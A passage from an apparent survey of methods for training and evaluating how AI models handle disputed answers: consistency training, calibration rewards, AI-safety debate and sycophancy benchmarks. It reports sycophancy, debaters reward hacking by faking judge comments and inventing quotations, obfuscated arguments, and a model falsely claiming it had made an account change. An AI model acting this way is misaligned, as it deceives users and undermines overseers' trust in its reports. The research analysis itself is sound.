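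Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested what happens when that behaviour is bad. The researchers made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model always confirmed it. These models then confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training that matched internal activity then raised their sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points. Training that matched replies raised it by an average of 10.0 points, but the direction of the change varied enough between runs that this could be chance.

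The two studies are compatible. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered plain questions well, so the training had good behaviour to copy. Africa and Mani likewise found that consistency training, averaged over several methods, barely affected sycophancy in models already tuned to follow instructions. A developer should therefore fix sycophancy on plain prompts first, then test for it again after consistency training.

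In a factual dispute, the method also teaches the model to repeat its mistakes as steadily as its right answers, because the target is the model's first answer even when that answer is wrong. This is acceptable if the user has offered only a preference. If the user's word is evidence, as it is for the threading, the method trains the model to ignore it.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The methods so far mostly train a model to keep or change its answer, but to reply well to the bicycle's owner, the assistant also has to change how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reinforcement learning on factual questions usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as most tests do.

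They had the model state its confidence, *q*, with each answer, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the assistant says "Italian" with confidence 0.7. If the frame is Italian, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, and the reward is 0.91. If the frame is English, the penalty is 0.7², or 0.49, and the reward is −0.49.

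Now suppose such frames really are Italian 70% of the time. The table shows the average reward for stating different levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence in "Italian" | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The average reward for an answer is highest when the model's stated confidence equals the true probability *p* that the answer is correct. The average is then *p*², so the model does best by giving the most likely answer. After the owner's objection, "English" with confidence 0.56 earns 0.31 on average, and "Italian" with confidence 0.44 earns 0.19. The model therefore does best by changing its answer to "English" while admitting that the two are almost equally likely, which is what the evidence supports.

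Damani and colleagues proved that the combined reward has both properties, and that not every penalty for bad calibration would work. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets a reward of 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the new reward, accuracy was almost the same as with the ordinary one (62.1% against 63.0%), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. The better calibration carried over to unfamiliar questions, but a gap of 0.21 is still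 large.

Nobody disputed the model's answers in these experiments. Kumaran and colleagues found that models overreact to opposing advice, so a model that is well calibrated on its first answer might not stay so after a user objects. A developer could apply the same reward to the confidence the model states after the objection, which would penalise the model both for lowering its confidence too much and for not lowering it at all.

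### Training for disputes that have no answer key

An assistant in a real dispute has no answer key, but several of these methods need one during training.

| Method | What training requires | How far the effect carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-Balanced Training | Right answers | From trivia to other sets of questions |
| DPO, in the study by Ma and colleagues | Right answers and notes that support them | To new questions of the same kinds |
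| Stated reliability, in the study by Yang and Yeung | How reliable each source is | To percentages, but not to wording such as "3 of 4 cases" |
| Separate rewards, in the study by Mohsin and colleagues | Evidence for each side | To new kinds of pressure |
| Consistency training | The model's own replies | To a different exam |
| Brier reward | Right answers | Partly, to six other sets of questions |

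Consistency training doesn't depend on a key, though Irpan and colleagues used one to make sure that the user's suggestion was wrong.

A model trained with an answer key can still learn to handle disputes where no key is available. The key is used to choose which replies to reward, but the model never sees it, so the model has to rely on clues that it would also have in a real dispute. For example, after Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a 70B model only on trivia, the rate at which it adopted misinformation on other kinds of question fell from 61% to 23%.

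A bigger obstacle is that the training disputes differ from the bicycle dispute. In the pressure examples that Ma and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues used, a user who offered no evidence was always wrong. A model can get those examples right by giving no weight to a user's unsupported claims. That habit would work well in the basement, where the question was which way a standard thread turns, but badly when the owner says what threads their own frame has.

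A developer could train the model with simulated users who say "No, it's English" about published standards, where they are often mistaken, and about their own frames, where they are more often right. Rewarding the model for calibrated confidence after each objection would encourage it to consider what the user is in a position to know. None of the studies above trained a model on facts that only the user could observe, so it is unclear whether the model would learn the distinction.

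The training target also need not depend on who turned out to be right. Yang and Yeung calculated the correct decision from the model's confidence and the source's reliability, so a model that followed good evidence to a false answer still got credit. In the frame example, the target after the owner's first objection would be a credence of 0.44 that the threads were Italian, whatever they actually were. This fits the standard of judging a reply by the evidence available at the time, but the developer has to supply the probabilities. If owners of Italian frames make the mistake 5% of the time and the developer assumes 20%, the model will learn to trust them too little.

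## Training with debate

Most of the training methods described so far need an answer key, which a developer has only for questions that somebody can already answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for questions that are too hard for the people supervising the model. Two models argue, a judge who may know much less than they do picks the winner, and the verdict is used as the reward in training.

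### How a debate narrows to one checkable point

Each debater sees the question and states an answer, and both may give the same one. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. The developer needs the debate only for training, and afterwards the model can give just its opening answer.

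In one example from the proposal, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses, and the judge never has to compare beaches, prices and weather.

Debate can narrow much larger questions in the same way. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below one million. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick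 calculations could settle every problem in PSPACE, a large class thought to include many problems that such a judge could never solve alone. They treat this as an analogy, since real judges and models don't play perfectly.

The method depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they tested only on a small scale. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge couldn't see. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of games with six pixels, whereas the judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the dishonest one didn't have to commit to one wrong digit at the start, the honest program won 74.4% of games.

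The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any, a restriction Irving and colleagues consider essential. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Where a dispute with a user differs

The threads on the user's frame are like the hidden coin. One debater could argue that most Italian frames have Italian threads, and the other that owners usually know their own bicycles, but they would never reach a point the judge could check until someone measured the shell or read the stamp. The basement dispute suits debate better, because the question of which way an Italian drive-side cup unscrews soon narrows to a line in a repair manual that the judge can read.

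The roles also differ, because the judge in a debate is a third party, while the bicycle's owner is the assistant's opponent, its audience and the person who orders the part. Debaters normally know more than the judge, but here the owner may have the best evidence. Irving and colleagues also worry that judges will favour what they already believe, and the owner starts with a belief about the question in dispute.

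The contest would also be uneven, because few users argue as fluently as an assistant. Irving and colleagues want debaters of similar strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The conversation isn't zero-sum either, since both sides want the user to order the right part. Debate therefore makes more sense in training, where another model can argue the user's side and a third can judge, than in a conversation with the user.

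### Training against a weaker judge

Early results were uneven, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, short debates between people didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Later debates helped judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but gave mixed results when the judge could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first improvement in judge accuracy from training the debaters.

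Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether debate stops a model from exploiting its judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model in training played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

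The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained one model with the judge but no critic, and another with rewards based directly on the right answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
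| Right answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point gain comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one. Debate's stability matters more than this gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

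The same training taught Bob to find steps that Alice had really skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. His instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward depended on defeating Alice. Developers therefore can't rely on an instruction to make an assistant concede when the user is right if its training rewards only winning.

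Bob also won unfairly until the researchers limited the length of his critiques. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques, and he won on almost every problem because the judge preferred long answers. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them somehow. But a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

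The judge's ability also mattered. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning privately and kept its replies under 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to the critique restored much of the lost accuracy, though she too began using capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, her extra reply made no difference.

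Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained an open Qwen model on easier mathematics. The solutions improved there too, but the critic learned to make spurious objections and increasingly exploited the judge. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, so the experiments aren't closely comparable. Still, better answers from Alice don't guarantee honest criticism from Bob, which matters if a developer wants to use both roles.

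### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what makes a critic useful to a judge, without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed.

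They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
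| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points, but it remained significant.

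In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge often just summarised what it had been told. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update that adds mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues report that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

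Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals didn't change the results. A single critique is therefore an efficient way to score replies, though Elasky and colleagues point out that longer exchanges might still be useful in training.

In the basement dispute, a judge with a repair manual could check a critic's claim about thread direction, but neither of them can look at the threads on the owner's frame. A critic who says "The owner would know" is offering testimony, and the judge can only estimate how reliable it is.

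### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. One pair was about whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight in the 1970s or had only explored the idea. The person then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, which is called a consultancy, and chose again.

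| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right answers given up | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 | 16 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

In the terms used for assistants, people had a cave rate of about 11% and a correction rate of 35% with debate. With consultancy, the rates were 44% and 41%, so people changed their minds about as often when they had been right as when they had been wrong. Consultancy also raised their confidence more than debate did.

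The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The people who read debates also began with more mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues deliberately included many people who held a false belief about the wider topic. Those people improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so debate reduced the effect of their earlier belief but didn't remove it. The researchers wrote the statements without expert review.

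AI judges had mixed results. Without being told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models probably knew many of the answers already.

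Using several judges can help if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's separate verdicts into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When people discussed the debate in a chat room, their confidence rose further but their accuracy barely changed. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Developers who use several judges should therefore collect their votes separately.

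### Consultancy and the assistant that insists

An assistant that keeps arguing for "Italian" puts the user in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The user hears one fluent speaker, who wasn't chosen for being honest or for being right about this frame. The user can ask questions, but nobody points out what the speaker left out. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that such a user may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

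*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on earlier experiments, describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. In both, a single model tries to satisfy a judge who may not know the answer. Raters' preference for agreement worsens this problem, because users are easiest to persuade of what they already think.

Unlike the consultants in Carro and colleagues' study, an assistant normally defends the answer it thinks most likely. Half of those consultants argued for a false answer they had been assigned, so a judge who believed every consultant would have been right only half the time. If an assistant is right 97% of the time about thread directions, a user who believes it will usually benefit. But the models in Elasky and colleagues' consultancies also argued for their own solutions, and they still made judges more likely to approve wrong ones.

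A user can also do things that the judge in an experiment can't, such as going home and reading the stamp on the cup. An assistant that sticks to its answer but says what would prove it wrong makes such checks easier, so it is much less like a consultant.

### How debate could train each response

None of these experiments trained a model to answer a user's objection. The designs below are proposals that combine parts researchers have tested separately.

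The debate should begin after the user objects. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater who abandons an answer partway through loses, so a debate that began with the assistant's first answer, "Italian," would teach it to defend that answer to the end. If the debate opens with its reply to the objection, the assistant can consider the objection and change its answer without penalty.

A critic should then attack whichever reply the assistant gives. If the assistant still says "Italian", the critic argues the user's side. If the assistant says "You're right, it's English", the critic argues that the user gave too little reason for that much certainty. The assistant then faces as much opposition for giving in as for holding its position. A critic that always took the user's side would not challenge an assistant that gave in.

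**Conceding.** Suppose the assistant has defended "Italian" and the critic then undermines that answer with a record that the old cups are stamped "1.370 x 24". If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with nothing for conceding, the assistant does best to keep arguing while there is any chance that the judge will believe it. The developer could instead give it a smaller reward, *s*, for conceding, and give the critic 1 − *s*. The assistant then does best to concede whenever its chance of winning is below *s*. With *s* at 0.3, it would concede if the stamp reduced its chance of winning to 5%, but not if it had a 97% chance of winning an argument about thread direction.

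A serious weakness of this approach is that the chance of winning depends on how persuasive the assistant is, so a more persuasive model would concede less often on the same evidence. If *s* is too high, the assistant will also give up answers that are probably right. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than training without a critic. A draw isn't quite the same as a rewarded concession, but the result is discouraging.

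Disputes about published facts are the easiest place to train an assistant to hold its position when it has good reason to. The critic could play a user who repeats an objection, remembers a different frame, or sometimes has the correct page of the manual and should win. Both sides could quote the manual, with software checking that each quotation is real. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which debaters quoted from a hidden story this way. The checks would prevent invented quotations like those Bob used against a weak judge.

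The judge should also be able to reward an answer that admits uncertainty. When an argument combines several weak clues, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each one, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated it. The judge should then not mark down an assistant that gives English a probability of 0.56 when the critic points out that the frame could be Italian, but should rule against it if it gives 0.95 with no better evidence.

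**Proposing a check.** Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. In the bicycle dispute, a critic could refute "Nobody can know" by naming a check, such as measuring the shell. The developer could let the debaters use such checks as follows:

1. A simulator like the one described earlier sets the threading, the shell's width and the stamp.
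2. Either debater may name one check.
3. Both say what each possible result would mean.
4. The simulator reveals the result, which neither debater can alter.
5. The judge gives a verdict.

The third step copies the commitment that helped the honest side in the digit game.

A purely zero-sum reward would still encourage checks for the wrong reason. Suppose the evidence gives English a probability of 0.56. A judge who follows that evidence will rule for English every time unless someone produces more evidence. If the user measures the shell, the reading has a 45% chance of favouring Italian, by the earlier calculation. The debater arguing for Italian should therefore ask for the measurement, while the one arguing for English should try to avoid it. Irving and colleagues expect this kind of behaviour because a debater who is behind has more to gain from an uncertain move.

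Users need checks even when the assistant has a slightly stronger case. The developer could therefore add the outcome-based reward described earlier, which the assistant receives when the user orders the right part. The judge could also count refusing an easy check against the debater who refuses. Irving and colleagues describe a similar pressure in a game where people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, he has effectively accepted her claim.

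If the simulator already includes the correct threading, the developer can reward the right order directly, without a debate. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about their own method, which they intend for tasks that have no answer key. For the bicycle, the outcome-based reward alone is simpler and probably better. Debate seems more promising for disputes over sources, such as when two studies contradict each other, because a judge can check quotations and reasoning even though the developer doesn't know the answer.

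| Response | Proposed design | Closest thing tested | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding | Pay part of the reward for giving up a lost point | Draws, which brought no benefit in preliminary runs | Whether the model concedes for good reasons |
| Holding | A critic argues the user's side, with verified quotations | A trained critic in mathematics, and verified quotations from a story | Whether the firmness carries over to real users |
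| Proposing a check | A simulator reveals the result of a named check | Debaters revealing pixels of a hidden digit | Checks in ordinary conversation |

### Arguments too long to refute

A debater can also win by making an argument too complicated to refute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no solution for it.

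Suppose a debater argues that a frame is English using 100 small claims about serial numbers, export records and the habits of particular builders. One claim is false, and the conclusion depends on it. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but find no single claim suspicious. Challenging one at random would find the error 1% of the time. In the prime-number game, by contrast, Bob can work out which half of the range contains Alice's mistake. The judge also cannot reject arguments for being long, because an honest argument may need to be long.

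*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial answer by requiring the side making the argument to break it into parts in a stable way, so that the conclusion remains likely even when the opponent is unsure about each part. For computer code, that means having enough tests that the case doesn't depend on any one of them. For the frame, the case would be stable if a stamp, a shell width and an old receipt all favoured English. The paper proves that an honest debater with a stable argument can win, but for some problems every efficient way of breaking down the argument may be unstable. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first end-to-end version with trained language models. They describe misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

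Most disputes about bicycle parts are short enough to avoid this problem, but a dispute about the long-term effects of a medicine may not be. The word limits that kept Bob under control could make it harder for an honest critic to explain where a long argument goes wrong.

### The danger of rewarding persuasion

Training a model to win debates also trains it to persuade. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this sounds dangerous, especially for models more capable than people. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but nobody has a definition of honesty that the reward could use, and the two might learn to support each other's lies. They rely on each debater's opponent to expose misleading statements, because doing so helps the opponent win.

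Once the assistant is deployed, it usually no longer has that opponent. The user then hears from only one model, which has practised convincing a judge, as in consultancy. Kenton and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because Alice learned fewer tricks when she trained against a critic. But they measured her accuracy in mathematics, so the results may not apply to conversation, where AI can already out-argue skilled people.

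The assistant could partly make up for the loss by supplying the opposing case itself. Irving and colleagues mention that models could simulate a debate before answering. The assistant could then give the user the best objection it found.

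## How to evaluate the three policies

A test of these policies has to distinguish a reasonable concession from capitulation, and a useful check from one that only sounds expert. Most of the experiments described so far measure how often a model keeps or changes its answer. None scores the checks that a model asks a user to carry out.

### A crossed test

The evaluator needs an answer key that neither the assistant nor the simulated user can see. For the bicycle dispute, a workshop could strip a few hundred old frames and record the threading, the shell width and any stamp on the cups. The evaluator then asks the assistant about each frame, marks its answers right or wrong, and challenges right and wrong answers in the same three ways. The table shows what an assistant that answered "Italian" should do.

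| The user's challenge | The threads are Italian (assistant right) | The threads are English (assistant wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare: "Are you sure?" | Keep the answer, slightly less confidently | The same, unless it can find a mistake |
| Misleading argument: "It has 24 threads per inch, so it's English" | Keep the answer and explain that both standards have 24 | The same, although the user's conclusion is true |
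| Sound evidence: "I measured the shell and it's 68 mm wide" | Move to English, although someone has recut this shell with Italian threads | Move to English |

A good assistant behaves almost the same way in both columns, because it can't tell which column a case belongs to. If it does better than that, it must be using information that isn't in the user's message. With an exam question, it may redo the calculation, or it may have been less confident in its wrong answers initially. With a bicycle frame, it has little other information to use, so a large difference between the columns might mean that the simulated users' wording reveals the answer.

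The test also needs a control in which the user only asks the model to double-check. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) included one in *Correction or Manipulation?*, which tested seven models on exam, science and mathematics questions. Depending on the model, the request alone changed 0 to 21% of right answers and 3 to 40% of wrong ones. To make sure that a model held its first answer, they kept only questions that it answered the same way four times. This makes the results cleaner, but it leaves out the questions on which a model is unsure, where a dispute matters most.

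Real users often apply pressure and offer evidence in the same message. The benchmark in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* includes a condition in which the user insists on one wrong answer while a passage supports another. The model starts with a third answer, so its reply shows whether it kept that answer, followed the user or followed the passage. In a bicycle version, the user could insist on English while the stamp on the cup gives a French size.

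### Judging by evidence and by outcome

The recut shell shows why an answer key isn't enough. Suppose the assistant initially gives Italian threading a probability of 0.70. A reading of 68 mm lowers that to about 0.21, so the assistant answers "probably English" and is wrong. An evaluator using only the key would fail this reply and pass an assistant that ignored the measurement, even though ignoring measurements would lead to far more wrong orders over a few hundred ordinary frames.

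Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support the model had for it at the time. They leave open how much weight a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise deserves, which they think depends on the assistant's role and the stakes. An evaluator has to settle this before scoring, preferably by writing down a likelihood ratio for each kind of challenge.

Those ratios may be wrong, and the evaluator can find out only by checking outcomes. In the worked example, the owner's "It's English" had a ratio of 3, so owners who say it should be right 56% of the time. If the workshop's records show that they are right 75% of the time, the ratio should have been 7, and the evaluator has been marking down assistants that trusted owners the right amount. One outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a reply, but the evaluator can use a few hundred to correct the ratios used to judge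 every reply.

### Cave rates, correction rates and discrimination

The cave rate and the correction rate are the simplest measures, and researchers already use both. Neither means much alone, because an assistant can get a perfect cave rate by never changing its answer or a perfect correction rate by always adopting the user's. Ma and colleagues had to measure both to find a trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting evidence.

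Basta and colleagues combine two similar rates using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. Let H be the share of disputes in which the assistant adopts the user's answer when the user is right, and F the share in which it does so when the user is wrong. Then

discrimination *d′* = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to concede *c* = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Suppose one assistant concedes to 80% of users who are right and 50% of users who are wrong, while a second concedes to 50% and 20%. The first has a much better correction rate but a much worse cave rate. Both have a *d′* of 0.84, so they are equally good at telling right users from wrong ones and differ only in how readily they concede (*c* is −0.42 for the first and 0.42 for the second).

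On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Mistral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B conceded in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, so its score can't be estimated reliably. Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only when a re-check or checkable grounds supported the change. When users claimed authority, Llama's concessions fell from 97% to 11% for wrong users, but also from 99% to 38% for right users. GPT-6 Luna conceded less to both kinds of user and was no better at telling them apart. The cave rate alone would have made the instruction look successful for both models.

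*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 23 models that saw wrong answers from supposed peers. The mitigations it compares generally made models more resistant only by making them less receptive. Deliberation was the exception, but only on questions the models could work out for themselves.

The evaluator should score what the assistant says separately from what it does. Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only for verified users. GPT-6 Luna sometimes gave up right answers under pressure, but it never broke this rule. Ministral 8B told 20% of verified users that it had made the change when it hadn't. In a bicycle test, the evaluator should therefore record which part the assistant orders or recommends, as well as what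 it says about the threads.

### Change in credence

After a weak objection, the assistant should keep its answer but become slightly less confident in it. Counting changed answers doesn't measure that drop in confidence. To measure it, the evaluator can ask the assistant for the probability that its answer is correct, both before and after the objection, and compare the change with the one Bayes' rule gives.

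*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) evaluates how a model responds to evidence without using an answer key. It asks the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence. The difference between that probability and the one the model states is its Bayesian error. On average, six models were off by about 0.31 when asked directly and by 0.43 when asked how often they would give the same answer in ten attempts, so the wording of the question affects the measured error.

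In the bicycle dispute, the evaluator can treat the owner's objection as the evidence. If the assistant states the same probabilities as in the earlier Bayesian example, it should raise its credence in English from 0.30 to 0.56. Moving to 0.85 would shift its log odds 2.35 times as far as it should, while moving only to 0.35 would disregard most of the evidence in the objection.

Atwell and colleagues also compare the effect of telling the model that the user believes something with the effect of telling it that a named third party does. In most of their tests the user's belief had the larger effect, which they count as sycophancy. That comparison is fair for conversation forecasts and moral judgments, where the user knows no more than anyone else. It would be unfair for the frame, because an owner's word deserves more weight than a stranger's. The evaluator should instead compare "I own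 it and it's English" with "My friend owns it and says it's English".

This measure tests whether a model is consistent with its own assumptions. A model that assumed a zero error rate for users could concede every time and get a perfect score, so the evaluator should also compare the model's assumed error rates with the workshop's records. Atwell and colleagues found that some models normally adjust too little to evidence, and that pressure from the user happened to move them closer to the Bayesian figure. Sycophancy can therefore look like better reasoning in an average score.

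A model's stated probability may not match what it believes. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that challenge experiments don't show how a model interpreted the challenge, or whether its later answer expresses a belief. The evaluator can reduce this doubt by asking the same question in several ways, including as a bet ("Which part would you order?"), and checking whether the answers agree.

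### Long conversations

For disputes that last several turns, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, introduced a benchmark called SYCON Bench. It has 500 conversations of five turns each, on debate topics, stereotypes and questions that contain a false assumption. It uses two measures:

- **Turn of Flip** is the average turn at which the model first departs from the position it is supposed to keep. Higher is firmer.
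- **Number of Flip** is the average number of times the model reverses its position from one turn to the next. Lower is steadier.

A model that answers Italian, Italian, English, Italian, English first flips at turn 3 and flips three times. In the debate conversations, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.83 for Turn of Flip and 2.63 for Number of Flip, so it changed its answer almost immediately and kept changing it. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 4.90 and 0.02.

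SYCON Bench treats every flip as a failure. That makes sense for the debate topics, because Hong and colleagues assigned the model a position and had the user repeat the same sentence of disagreement without any argument. But in a factual dispute, the user may read the stamp on the cup at turn 3, and the best assistant would then flip exactly once. An evaluator could adapt the measures by introducing decisive evidence at a known turn. Flipping before that turn, or flipping back under later pressure, would count as capitulation. Failing to flip after the evidence appears would count as entrenchment.

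The evaluator should also check whether the model knew the answer. Hong and colleagues asked models directly about false assumptions they had accepted, and the models called them false in 51% to 75% of cases. The remaining cases may reflect ignorance, which training against capitulation wouldn't fix.

### Scoring a check

No published benchmark seems to score the checks an assistant suggests to a user, so the measures in this table are proposals, though some are based on existing methods.

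| Quality | How to measure it | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating power | Expected information gain, from running the check under both claims | A standard measure for choosing experiments |
| Cost | The user's time and money, and the risk of damage | Routine in experimental design |
| Independence | How often the result changes when the assistant's first answer is swapped | Nothing for disputes |
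| Completion | The share of users who report a usable result | Nothing for disputes |
| Updating afterwards | The gap between stated credence and Bayes' rule after each possible result | The Bayesian error, not yet applied to checks |

The evaluator can measure a check's discriminating power by using the workshop's records to see how often a result, such as the shell's width, points to the right standard. Asking another model to rate the check would be easier but risky. *MuSeToM* (2026) tested whether models could predict if a character in a story would change their mind after a new cue. When two versions of a story differed only in whether the cue was sufficient or merely relevant, models got both right 26.7% of the time. A model with this weakness might well approve a check that is relevant but not sufficient, such as counting the threads per inch.

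A check is independent if its result doesn't depend on what either side already believes. Measuring a shell is an independent check. Asking the same assistant to "double-check" isn't, and neither is a search if the assistant looks only for pages about Italian frames with Italian threads. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that if a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis and the user treats them as independent evidence, even a perfectly rational user will be misled. The evaluator can test for independence by rerunning the dispute with the assistant starting from "English" and seeing whether the same check gives a different result.

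Simulated users can show whether people could follow the instructions, including users who misread the ruler or measure the wrong part. But simulations can't show whether people would actually do the checks, and chat logs leave out what users do offline. The evaluator therefore has to propose checks to real users and ask a few days later whether they did them. Suppose 100 users receive a proposal, 40 answer the follow-up and 28 of those did the check. The completion rate is 70% among those who answered, but it could be between 28% and 88% for the whole group.

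To test how the assistant updates, the evaluator should supply each possible result, including the one that counts against the assistant's answer. The assistant's credence should move as far as Bayes' rule requires in either direction. If the user reports "about 69", the assistant should barely change its credence and ask for the stamp.

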